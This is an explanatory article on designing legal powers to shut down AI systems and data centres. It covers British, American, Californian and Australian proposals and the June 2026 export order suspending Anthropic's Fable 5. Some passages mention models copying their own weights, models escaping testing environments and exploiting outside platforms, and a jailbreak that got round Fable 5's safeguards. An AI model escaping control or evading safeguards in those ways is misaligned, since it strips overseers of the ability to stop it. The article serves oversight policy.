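# Legal powers to order the shutdown of AI systems and data centres: how to design the grounds, limits and safeguards

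## What a shutdown power is and where the proposals stand

A shutdown power is a statutory power to order an AI system or a data centre to stop operating. A minister or a government agency usually holds it, and the order goes to the company that runs the system or the building. In 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States proposed several such powers, and California published a plan for one. None had become law by early December 2026.

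Newspapers mostly write of an AI "kill switch". The phrase misleadingly suggests a single button, but a large AI system runs on many machines and people may have to stop it in several places. In security policy, the term also means a hidden way for a manufacturer or a hostile state to disable equipment from a distance. One MP used it in that sense in the House of Commons on 16 June 2026, in the same debate that covered the main British proposal for stopping AI. He said that Norway and Denmark had discovered kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The two meanings are related because an intruder would want to find any channel that lets a government stop a data centre remotely.

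### What there is to stop

An AI model is, physically, a very large file of numbers called model weights. Training is a long computation that gradually adjusts these weights until the model produces useful outputs. The model can answer a user only when a computer loads the weights into memory and runs the user's input through them, a process called inference. Most people reach the model through a service, such as a website, an app or an interface through which other companies' software sends requests. The service runs in a data centre, a building or group of buildings full of computers that serve many users and often many separate customers.

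An order could apply at any of these layers, and the results differ a good deal.

A company can quickly close the service to everybody or only to some people, and can easily reopen it. In June 2026 the US government withdrew foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, cited that decision in the June debate as a warning about dependence on American suppliers. But after a service closes, the company's own staff may still use the model, and so may any automated agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) that the company runs inside its own network.

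Ending inference goes further. Engineers stop the programs that run the model, and it then produces no output for anyone on those machines. The weights stay in storage, so the company can restart the model once it has fixed the fault.

Deleting a model's weights would be permanent if every copy were deleted, but that is hard to achieve. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and an order to the developer will not recall those copies. The same problem arises if someone steals the weights from a company or, in principle, if a model copies its own weights to outside machines. Such self-copying is one form of what specialists call loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals its developer or operator did not intend and cannot readily be stopped. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens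 of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Such an escape need not involve the weights. If a model accesses systems it was not meant to while its weights stay where they were, stopping inference at the source ends its activity but does not undo the damage already done.

Cutting the power to a data centre stops everything inside it, so the harm depends on who else uses it. Alex Sobel, the Labour and Co-operative MP behind the main British proposal, told the Commons that one of the four types of data centre is specialised for the heavy computing that AI needs. Closing one of those would presumably hurt fewer bystanders than closing a general cloud facility. Westminster Brief records that when the House of Lords debated the same Bill on 14 July 2026, a speaker described data centres as holding everything from NHS patient records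 to financial systems. The British cloud market is also concentrated. Onwurah quoted a Competition and Markets Authority estimate that Amazon and Microsoft together have 70% to 80% of it. A widely used model may run in several data centres at once, some of them abroad, so a badly aimed order could interrupt a hospital's services without stopping the model.

### Acts, amendments, regulations and orders

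In both countries, a proposal of this kind starts as a bill. It becomes law, as an Act, once both chambers of the legislature have agreed on the same text and the monarch or president has approved it. Congress can override a president who refuses. An amendment is a proposed change to a bill. In the Commons, an amendment that would add a new section is called a "new clause" and given a number, so the main British proposal is known as NC12.

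An Act can create a power directly. It can also authorise a minister or an agency to fill in the detail later through regulations, which have the force of law but get less scrutiny than the Act. Whoever holds the power uses it by issuing an order, an instruction to a particular company to do a particular thing. British texts call this a direction.

NC12 shows why the steps matter. Under the clause, regulations "may confer" on the Secretary of State, the senior minister in charge of a department, powers to direct the shutdown of data centres or of AI systems in them. If Parliament had passed the clause unchanged, no minister could have ordered a shutdown under it until the government made the regulations, and the word "may" would have left the government free not to make them.

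A government's power to order a shutdown also differs from a company's duty to be capable of one. The duty might require an operator to install the necessary equipment, document who does what, and rehearse, but the company still decides whether to shut down. A power gives that decision to the state. A legislature can enact either one alone, but each is weaker without the other. If there is no duty, a minister may order a shutdown that nobody at the company knows how to carry out. A company under a duty alone may be able to shut down but decline to, because it disagrees about the danger or fears losing business.

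NC12 would have created a shutdown power and also required regulations obliging data centre operators to have suitable technical infrastructure, provide secure channels for the minister's messages, hold regular emergency exercises and follow a set process before restarting.

### The British proposals

Supporters of a shutdown power want a government to be able to stop a dangerous system quickly and lawfully, whether or not the company agrees. Opponents, including the British government, reply that an order that applies in one country achieves little against models that people can still use or build in another.

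In Britain that argument has centred on one government bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers introduced on 12 November 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill 2024-26*. The Bill updates the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, the country's only cross-sector cyber security rules. It would bring data centres above a certain size under those rules as essential services, which made it the obvious place for anyone who wanted a power over data centres to propose one. Regulated companies would have to notify the authorities of a serious incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it and send a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

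Sobel drew up his new clause with ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation of AI. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes their work together and quotes his argument to *The Telegraph* that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts". ControlAI also presents the clause as possibly the first legal definition of superintelligence anywhere. That description is generous, because the term appears only in a list of subjects for six-monthly reports to Parliament, and no power depends on it.

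By 3 June 2026 the clause had eleven co-sponsors, listed in UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). Seven were Labour MPs, including John McDonnell and Dawn Butler. Two were Conservatives, former science minister George Freeman and Sir Desmond Swayne, and the others were Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru and the independent Iqbal Mohamed. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported at the time that the government did not support the clause. Sobel also raised the issue in a debate on 2 June, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), where he named climate and nature, and "artificial intelligence and data centres", as two types of national emergency that call for long-term planning.

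NC12 reached the floor of the Commons on 16 June at report stage, when all MPs can propose changes to a bill that a committee has already examined. MPs debated it in one group with many other new clauses and amendments. Only a few proposals in such a debate go to a vote. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists three that did: a strategy on digital sovereignty, a register of hostile foreign powers, and a limit on sharing information with countries that cannot guarantee a fair trial. MPs defeated all three. NC12 was not on the list, and the Bill passed its third reading the same day without a vote.

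NC12 lapsed without a vote, but it would probably have lost. Its eleven signatories came from across the House, which shows that it had cross-party support but not that it was close to a majority. The digital sovereignty clause also had support in several parties, and MPs rejected it by 255 votes to 77.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, then took up the idea in the Lords with his own amendment. At the start of September, peers were publicly calling for a kill switch as a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported their call alongside a different complaint, that British firms would still rely too heavily on foreign technology.

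The government rejected the idea within days. It argued that blocking access to a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if the same system remained available elsewhere or someone developed it there, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relayed the BBC's report on 11 September.

The strength of that reason depends on the emergency. If the danger is a model that people all over the world can reach, a British order would cut off British users but leave an attacker in another country with full access, so the government's point looks right. But if someone is running an attack from machines in a British data centre, the order would reach those machines. This is one of the cases that Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, gave for the amendment, according to Computer Weekly. The attacker might well set up again abroad, but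 that takes time, and time to disconnect and repair the systems under attack may be most of what an emergency order can provide. The refusal, as reported, does not address this case.

Five weeks later, the government proposed its own clause. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* dates it to 19 October and gives its purpose as finding out how AI cyber security incidents occur and preventing repeats, with regulations and consultation to follow. Ministers did not present it as a kill switch. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read it as extending to AI companies anywhere in the world. If that reading is correct, the clause is somewhat at odds with the September argument that British law cannot reach dangers from abroad.

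Criticism of the Bill as a whole continued on 16 November, when the Lords' National Resilience Committee said the government appeared "complacent" and found that the Bill fell short of the security standards the country needs (Martin, 2026, *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). The committee was concerned with cyber security in general, above all attacks from Russia, China and Iran, so its criticism supports the shutdown power only indirectly.

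On 24 November the Commons considered the Lords' changes to the Bill, and MPs rejected Lords Amendment 108 by 260 to 98 (Ayes and Noes, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). This was probably not a vote on the kill switch amendment from Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer. No Liberal Democrat MP voted on either side, which would be strange if the amendment had been his. Business Quarter's description of the Bill a few days later mentions reporting and notification duties but no shutdown power, though an article about notification might have left one out. Neither source shows whether peers ever voted on his amendment.

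The Bill goes back to the Lords on 7 December 2026. It can become an Act only when both Houses agree on every word, and it can pass between them until they do.

### The American proposals

The main federal bill is the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002 to allow a shutdown order after a "covered incident", which the bill defines as one of four kinds of occurrence. Senators blocked a separate proposal in the Senate in September.

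H.R. 9917 will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, about four weeks from now, unless both chambers pass it and the president signs it first. If it expires, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, which would also give them a chance to redraft it.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September 2026 that called for a panel of experts to advise on AI safety (Ruskin, 2026, *Newsom Orders Formation of State AI Panel to Study 'Kill Switch' Options*). An executive order is an instruction from a governor or president to the officials under them. It is not a statute, and this one gave nobody the power to shut down an AI system. Newsom also told state agencies to speed up work on two recent laws, one on independent organisations that check AI systems for safety and the other on a public register of AI auditors, and gave the panel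 60 days.

Newsom named the four members on 23 September. Jason Goldman, once a product leader at Google and Twitter, was the White House's first chief digital officer. Gillian Hadfield teaches at Johns Hopkins and works on AI alignment and on how to design AI laws and regulation. Alondra Nelson, of the Institute for Advanced Study, was once acting head of the White House science office, and Rob Reich of Stanford University advised the federal AI Safety Institute. Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) described the proposal at that point as a duty on companies to develop an emergency shutoff for frontier models, meaning the most capable ones.

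The resulting report, published on 18 November, added a state power to the duty on companies proposed two months earlier. Companies would have to develop verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The shutdown power is part of a larger package, under which the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, require independent testing from training through to deployment, and be able to cap "recursive self-improvement", the use of AI to design its own successor without human input. California's Government Operations Agency wrote the report in consultation with the four experts and the state's emergency services office, so not every recommendation can be attributed to the panel.

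The California governor's announcement summarises the shutdown authority in half a sentence, which ties it to "an emergency". *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters news report carried by Lost Coast Outpost, describes officials ordering an emergency shutdown of systems "they deem dangerous". A legislator could draft quite different clauses from these two phrases, because the first refers to an event and the second to an official's opinion of a product.

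Newsom offered the plan as a substitute for federal action, accusing President Trump of leaving regulation to the companies. The plan does not yet bind any company, because the state legislature would first have to turn the recommendation into a bill and pass it. Newsom is unlikely to sign that bill himself, since his final term ends in January 2027.

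## Checking what British and American law already allows

Anyone drafting a shutdown power should first check whether the government already has one under a law written for another purpose. Legislatures have given ministers and presidents broad powers to respond to cyber attacks, floods and wars, and to control sensitive exports. Some of these powers could apply to a data centre or the company that runs an AI model. To judge each power, the drafter needs to know who may use it, on what ground, against whom, how fast it works and how long it lasts.

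### National security directions in the British Bill

The nearest British equivalent is clause 43 of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the Bill that Sobel tried to amend with NC12. The clause would let the Secretary of State give a company a direction on national security grounds. The Bill is not yet law, but if it passes, ministers would have this power whether or not Parliament ever adds a kill switch.

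The *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, divide the test into two parts. First, the minister must consider that a "security or operational compromise" of a relevant computer network or system, or the threat of one, poses a risk to national security. Second, the direction must be necessary and proportionate in the interests of national security. On necessity, the department expects the minister to ask whether anything else would deal with the threat. On proportionality, the minister might weigh the economic impact, the cost of complying and any harmful consequences.

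A direction can go only to a "regulated person". That includes cloud companies, firms that manage other organisations' IT, data centres above the size threshold, and operators of essential services such as energy, water and health care. A company that provides these services in Britain is covered even if it is established elsewhere, as the law firm Travers Smith explains in *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. The definition of a data centre includes its electricity supply and cooling.

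The minister may require or prohibit specific actions, and the Bill's list of possible requirements is open-ended. In DSIT's example, which is mild, a hostile state's hackers are hiding in the network of an essential service, and the minister tells the operator to confirm that they are there and remove them. But running a particular model is also an action, so the minister could probably use the clause to order an operator to stop running one. An order to close a whole data centre would be harder to justify as proportionate, because many other services might depend on it, though the wording does not rule it out.

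The power could work quickly, because the minister may skip the normally required consultation with the recipient where it is impracticable or would harm national security. The minister may also withhold the reasons and forbid the company to reveal that the direction exists. If the direction conflicts with one of the company's regulatory duties, the minister can notify the company that the direction takes priority. That could matter a good deal to a data centre operator whose other duties concern keeping services running. A business that disobeys faces a penalty of up to £17 million or 10% of turnover, whichever is higher, and up to £100,000 for each further day. The requirements stay in place until the minister varies or revokes them.

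The main weakness of clause 43 for this purpose is the word "compromise". A model that breaks out of the space its operator gave it and tampers with the data centre's systems has plainly compromised them. But if a customer uses a model to design a pathogen, every computer involved may be working as its owner intended, so clause 43 would seem not to apply. If machines in a British data centre are used to attack a hospital, the hospital's system is compromised but the data centre's may not be, and the explanatory notes leave it unclear whether a minister could then direct the data centre.

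The developer of a model may also fall outside the clause, because making an AI model does not in itself turn a company into a regulated person. Smith notes that the developer could come under the Bill as a "critical supplier" if an energy company or data centre uses its model. But a regulator would have to designate the developer first, and should do so before an emergency begins.

Kelly reports that Lord Clement-Jones wants a power to halt a "runaway system before it can compromise our critical national infrastructure". Clause 43 already covers the threat of a compromise, so ministers would not have to wait for the damage. Given these limits, his case for a separate power is stronger where the danger is of another kind, or where the company best placed to stop the model is not a regulated person.

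The UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) also includes two government amendments from August that would reword the Bill's summary of these directions. One would describe them more loosely, as available "in particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests". The other would delete the words "on the Secretary of State", which suggests that someone else might also exercise the power.

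MPs had already worried about who would see the directions. Hansard (2026) records that Ben Spencer, a Conservative, asked whether Parliament would have a way to scrutinise a direction even when ministers had redacted it, and the minister said it would. Spencer raised it again two weeks later on a point of order.

### The Civil Contingencies Act

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is Britain's general law for disasters. Part 2 lets the government make temporary emergency regulations, which can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. They can require people to do something or stop doing it, authorise the seizure or destruction of property, and give a minister power to issue orders, even orally.

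Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 defines an "emergency" as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the United Kingdom, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to its security. Only the harms listed in the Act count as damage to human welfare. They include loss of life, illness, damage to property, and disruption to communications, transport, health services or supplies of money, food, water and energy. The event may happen abroad.

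An AI system disabling the power grid would clearly qualify as an emergency, whoever controlled it. It is less clear whether a system that had escaped its developer's control but had not yet harmed anyone would qualify. The government could not rely on a threat to national security alone, because that part of the definition requires war or terrorism. It would have to argue that the escape threatened one of the listed harms, and that the emergency had begun or was about to begin.

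The monarch makes the regulations by Order in Council, on ministers' advice. A senior minister may make them directly if waiting for the Order would cause serious delay. Either way, the need must be urgent, and existing law must be too slow, too uncertain or not effective enough. The regulations must be proportionate to the emergency and compatible with human rights law. They cannot ban strikes, and the heaviest punishment for breaking them is three months in prison or a fine. They lapse after 30 days, though the government can make new ones. They also lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them.

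In a sufficiently grave emergency, the government could lawfully use this Act to close a British data centre or stop a model running there. It would first have to write the regulations, choose whom they bind, and work out what the company should do. Officials could draft regulations in advance, but the Act doesn't require data centres to install the equipment or rehearse a shutdown, whereas NC12 would have. The regulations could apply to a foreign developer, but the government would have little means of making it obey.

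Governments have also been reluctant to use the Act. Ministers did not use Part 2 even in the Covid-19 pandemic, when they relied on public health law and a new Act instead. This may show that Part 2 is a last resort, or that ministers prefer a specific power when they can get one.

### The October clause on AI incidents

In late summer 2026, British ministers acted as though their existing powers were not enough. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that in August they were considering extra measures for essential services, including a possible ban on buying from risky suppliers. Such a ban would keep a product out of a hospital or power station but would not stop it running elsewhere. On 4 September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that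 pose serious national security risks.

That is close to the kill switch that the government rejected a week later. The two positions are compatible, since a minister may want to restrict access to a model in some cases without wanting a power to close data centres. But the exploration suggests that the government doubted whether it could restrict access under existing law.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave a fuller account on 12 October in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). He told MPs that the government was planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, and that it must be able to establish what went wrong, contain the risks and help those affected. He described this as a first step. On the Bill, he said the government was considering how to make AI cyber and loss-of-control risks "better understood and protected against". His examples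 were reporting near misses, reducing AI risk across organisations and learning lessons from incidents. He did not propose a shutdown power, although officials may need some authority over the company involved to contain an incident.

The government tabled its clause a week later. As Smith describes it, ministers would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and make developers test their own models. Companies that refused could face sanctions. These are mostly powers to gather information, so a minister who learned from an inspection that a model was dangerous would still need some other authority to stop it.

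Regulations under the clause might go further, since restricting a model would sometimes be the obvious way to prevent a repeat. But ministers would have to consult and make those regulations first, so they would have no power to use under the clause on the day the Bill becomes law.

Smith objects that the government introduced the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, leaving Parliament almost no time to examine it. She also cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. She attributes the delays to regulatory friction. If she is right, even powers that ministers never use could reduce Britain's access to new models, and a shutdown power would presumably reduce it further.

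### Export controls and the order of 12 June 2026

The United States government has already done something very like shutting down an AI model, using a law that Congress wrote for a different purpose.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes it as essentially the company's Mythos model with safeguards that block dangerous uses. Within days, officials learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round those safeguards. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Alan Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, writes that it came from a company that both Anthropic and the government trusted, reportedly Amazon. He sets out two conflicting accounts of what followed.

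David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. He said the government asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and acted only when the company refused. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The company also said that other public models could do the same, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence.

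At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The department ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. HSF Kramer reports that the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

The rule allowed Americans to go on using both models. But Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationality and had no time to build a way of checking, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. The company said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable. A drafter could easily cause the same result by accident, by writing a rule that a company cannot apply selectively and setting a deadline too short to change that.

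The order was narrower than a shutdown in another respect, because American staff at Anthropic could lawfully have kept the models running inside the company. The order may have been enough if the worry was foreign hackers, but it would not have stopped a model from acting on its own.

The department lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5 stayed restricted (Fortune, 2026). Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would restore access the next day. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the decision to extra safeguards Anthropic had added. Lutnick gave a vaguer explanation, writing that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure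 that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to a later report in Fortune (2026). Another company would find it hard to tell from these explanations what it would have to do to get a similar order lifted.

### Whether the order was lawful

The Commerce Department had not published its letter when Rozenshtein wrote, but he correctly guessed the mechanism. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department can send a company an "is informed" letter, notifying it that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. The department has used such letters fairly often to stop sales of advanced chips to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Those letters concerned particular buyers, whereas this order covered every foreigner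 in the world, which was unprecedented.

The difficult legal question is whether a person who types a question into an AI model and reads the answer has received an export. Rozenshtein considers three things the government might be controlling.

The first is the model's weights, the clearest example of technology that a company could export. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use the model, so a control on weights would affect only some of the company's foreign employees. Those employees might include the people needed to fix the fault.

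The second is dangerous output. The export rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyber attack might count. If so, that would justify blocking answers that contain such instructions. To justify blocking every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work, which the two sides disputed.

The third is any use of the running model. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend them to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

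The legal basis looked weaker once Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce had cited a rule about military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, although the order covered all foreign nationals. The department also relied on the "deemed export" rule, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as sending it to that person's country. That rule requires a "release" of the technology, but Commerce said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

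The government's best answer is probably to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. If users can extract a model's abilities that way, access starts to resemble a transfer. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can laboriously work out a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules do not treat showing a foreigner that version as a deemed export. The comparison is persuasive on the text of the rules, but a court might defer more to the government on national security. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

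Rozenshtein's main argument does not depend on the outcome of such a case. He thinks the legal basis is at least plausible, and he sees this as a problem because the Commerce Department could switch off a leading model by private letter, on contested facts, with no published standard for how dangerous a model must be and no set process for deciding. He argues that if the federal government is going to treat these models as assets it can switch on and off, Congress needs to set the standards and the process.

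He also points out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked for something similar days earlier. Amodei wanted the government to be able to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The government issued the order while Anthropic was fighting a separate Pentagon blacklisting in court, and it reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with comparable cyber abilities. This does not prove favouritism, but nobody could check for it because there was no published standard.

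Critics with different views of regulation made similar complaints. The R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, asked whether the government now had a kill switch for every vulnerability, whoever reported it. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion article by a supporter of AI oversight, called export control the fastest and least accountable instrument available. Ten days before the order, the White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing new models and said it was not introducing compulsory licensing.

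### The other American emergency powers

Three older statutes might also support a shutdown. The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, has analysed powers of this kind as ways for the government to oversee advanced AI. All three statutes give the president powers that can be used quickly once their conditions are met. Section 706 of the Communications Act has separate rules for radio and wires.

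| Power | Ground | What it reaches | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | A declared national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad | Transactions and property in which a foreign country or national has an interest | One year, which the president can renew |
| Defense Production Act | Action necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence | Companies' contracts, materials, services and facilities | As the order provides, while Congress keeps the Act in force |
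| Section 706, radio | A proclaimed war, threat of war, public peril, disaster or other national emergency | Radio stations and certain transmitting devices | As long as the president sees fit |
| Section 706, wire | A proclaimed state or threat of war involving the United States | Any facility or station for wire communication | Until six months after the war or threat ends, or earlier if Congress decides |

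IEEPA, the basis for most American economic sanctions, is the most flexible. The Treasury has already used it to restrict some cloud services to Russia, so a ban on foreign access to a model would have a precedent of sorts. But according to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, it is a shakier basis for the June order than export law. Congress has barred the president from using IEEPA to restrict "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. IEEPA also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. And the requirement for a foreign threat would be hard to meet if an American model malfunctioned in an American data centre and harmed only Americans, which is one of the main situations a shutdown power is supposed to deal with.

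The Defense Production Act has no such requirement, but its main purpose is to get companies to produce things. The president can make a company accept a government order and fill it before other customers' orders, and can allocate materials and facilities. A lawyer might argue that the government could remove a dangerous model from the computers running it by claiming them all for defence work. This would be an odd use of the Act, and a company would have good grounds to challenge it. Most of the Act expires unless Congress periodically renews it, so a drafter has to check that the relevant part is in force.

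Section 706 of the Communications Act comes closest to a power of closure. It lets the president close a facility for wire communication and remove its equipment, but only if there is a war or the threat of one. The Act defines wire communication broadly enough to include services incidental to sending signals by cable, which may cover a data centre's network connections. It is much less certain that a building full of processors training a model counts as a communication facility. The section's radio power is available in any national emergency, but a data centre does not depend on a radio station. Congress passed the original statute in 1934, and a president who used it against an AI company would be relying on a court to interpret it very broadly.

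### A gap to fill or a power to limit

An explicit power would fill a gap in both countries' law. In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act covers only grave and urgent emergencies, clause 43 applies only when a system has been compromised, and the October clause is mainly about investigation. None of them might clearly apply if a minister learned that a model in a British data centre was helping somebody to make a weapon, but no system had been compromised and no attack was imminent. In the United States, the gap is widest for a purely domestic accident. Export controls worked in June only because a company could not separate its foreign users from its American ones. A company that had checked its users' nationality could have obeyed the order and kept the model running for Americans.

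The other conclusion is that governments can already do much of this, and that a new statute would be valuable for the limits it sets. The June order strongly supports this view. Its doubtful legal basis did not make it less effective, since Anthropic publicly disagreed with it but complied the same evening. Just Security argues that unless the government accepts broader safety rules for AI, private letters to single companies may be the only tool Commerce has. Anthropic said it supports a power to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair statutory process, but it did not consider the June order to be such a process.

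The two conclusions lead to different drafts. A drafter who wants to fill a gap will write the trigger broadly enough to cover cases that existing law misses. A drafter who wants limits has a harder job, because adding a new power with safeguards does not by itself restrict the existing ones. If Congress passed a shutdown statute with a high evidential standard and a right to a hearing, the Commerce Department could still avoid both by sending an "is informed" letter. To prevent this, the statute would have to forbid the use of export controls and similar powers for the same purpose, or at least apply the same safeguards to them.

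Britain already has part of such a rule. Ministers may use the Civil Contingencies Act only where existing law is inadequate, so they would find emergency regulations harder to justify once Parliament had passed a dedicated shutdown power. Clause 43 has a weaker version, under which the department expects the minister to look for other means before giving a direction.

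## How other emergency statutes set their conditions

A drafter with either aim can start from conditions that other legislatures have written. Australia has the closest model, which lets ministers intervene when a serious incident hits critical infrastructure. The United States has a power covering the electricity grid, the European Union has several covering AI products and online platforms, and Canada once proposed a single-sentence power to stop an AI system. Most of these powers are new or have little record of use, so they are much better evidence of what legislators thought a government should have to prove than of what works in an emergency.

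### Australia's test for stepping in

Part 3A of Australia's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* lets the Home Affairs minister act when the company running critical infrastructure is not dealing with an incident. Parliament added Part 3A through the *Security Legislation Amendment (Critical Infrastructure) Act 2021*, at first only for serious cyber security incidents. A later amending Act (Australian Government, 2024) extended it to other kinds of incident, so a flood can now qualify as well as a cyber attack.

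The head of the department applies to the minister, who must be satisfied of four things:

- An incident has occurred, is occurring or is imminent.
- It has affected, is affecting or is likely to affect a critical infrastructure asset. An effect on the asset's availability, integrity or reliability counts, and so does one on the confidentiality of its information.
- There is a material risk that the incident seriously prejudices Australia's social or economic stability, its defence or its national security. If the incident relates to a declared national emergency, the minister can skip this condition.
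- No existing federal, state or territory regulatory system could provide a practical and effective response.

The third condition loosens the evidential standard. "Satisfied" is a stronger test than "suspects", but the minister need only be satisfied that a risk exists. The fourth condition makes the power a last resort in law, but it does not stop the government from using another law to avoid the safeguards in Part 3A. Export controls would leave the same loophole in an American statute.

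Once the four conditions are met, the minister can authorise three measures. The mildest is a direction to hand over information. The next is an "action direction", which requires a company to do something or stop doing it and is the measure most like a shutdown order. Before giving an action direction, the minister must also be satisfied that it is reasonably necessary and proportionate, and that compliance is technically feasible. The company must also be unwilling or unable, in the minister's view, to take all reasonable steps itself, so a company already taking those steps cannot be given an action direction, however serious the incident.

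Under these conditions, American officials in June 2026 would have had to ask whether Anthropic could shut out only foreign users in the time allowed. That might not have stopped the order, since switching off both models for everybody was feasible. But someone would have had to decide that losing the models altogether was proportionate, and the public record does not show that anyone did.

The third measure, an "intervention request", allows the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber and signals intelligence agency, to work on the company's computers itself. The agency may alter or delete programs and data, disconnect machines from a network, or take them away. Police may use reasonable force against property to get the agency's staff into a building, but nobody may use force against a person.

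An intervention request requires a cyber security incident, and the minister must be satisfied that an action direction would not be a practical and effective response. The Prime Minister and the Defence Minister must both agree. They can agree by telephone if they make a written record within 48 hours. Neither an action direction nor an intervention request may involve offensive cyber action against whoever caused the incident.

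### Procedure, expiry and review in Australia

Before authorising an action direction or an intervention, the minister must show the company a draft and give it 24 hours to respond, unless the delay would defeat the purpose. The minister must decide personally and send a copy of the authorisation within 48 hours to the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, an independent watchdog. The official who issues the direction must use the exact words the minister approved.

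An authorisation lasts at most 20 days. The minister can replace it with an identical one as often as necessary, but must take into account how many there have already been. The minister must revoke an authorisation early if satisfied that the incident no longer requires it.

Breaching an action direction is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, unless the company took all reasonable steps to comply. A company that obeys in good faith is protected from damages claims, which matters to a data centre operator whose customers might sue over lost service. The government must pay reasonable compensation if the Act operates to take property on unfair terms. It must also describe every direction in a report to Parliament's intelligence committee.

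Court review is the weakest part. The 2021 Act exempted Part 3A decisions from the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act, which offers the simplest way to challenge a federal government decision. A company can still ask the High Court or the Federal Court to rule that the minister exceeded the power, but on narrower grounds.

No minister is publicly known to have given an action direction or sent in the Signals Directorate. Any secret use should eventually show up in the department's annual report to Parliament, which must count the authorisations of each kind. The law firm Lander & Rogers expected ministers to use the powers sparingly, partly because a lawful authorisation requires a complicated technical and legal assessment during a crisis. Drafters should take that difficulty seriously, because officials have to establish that each condition protecting the company is met while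 they are still dealing with the incident.

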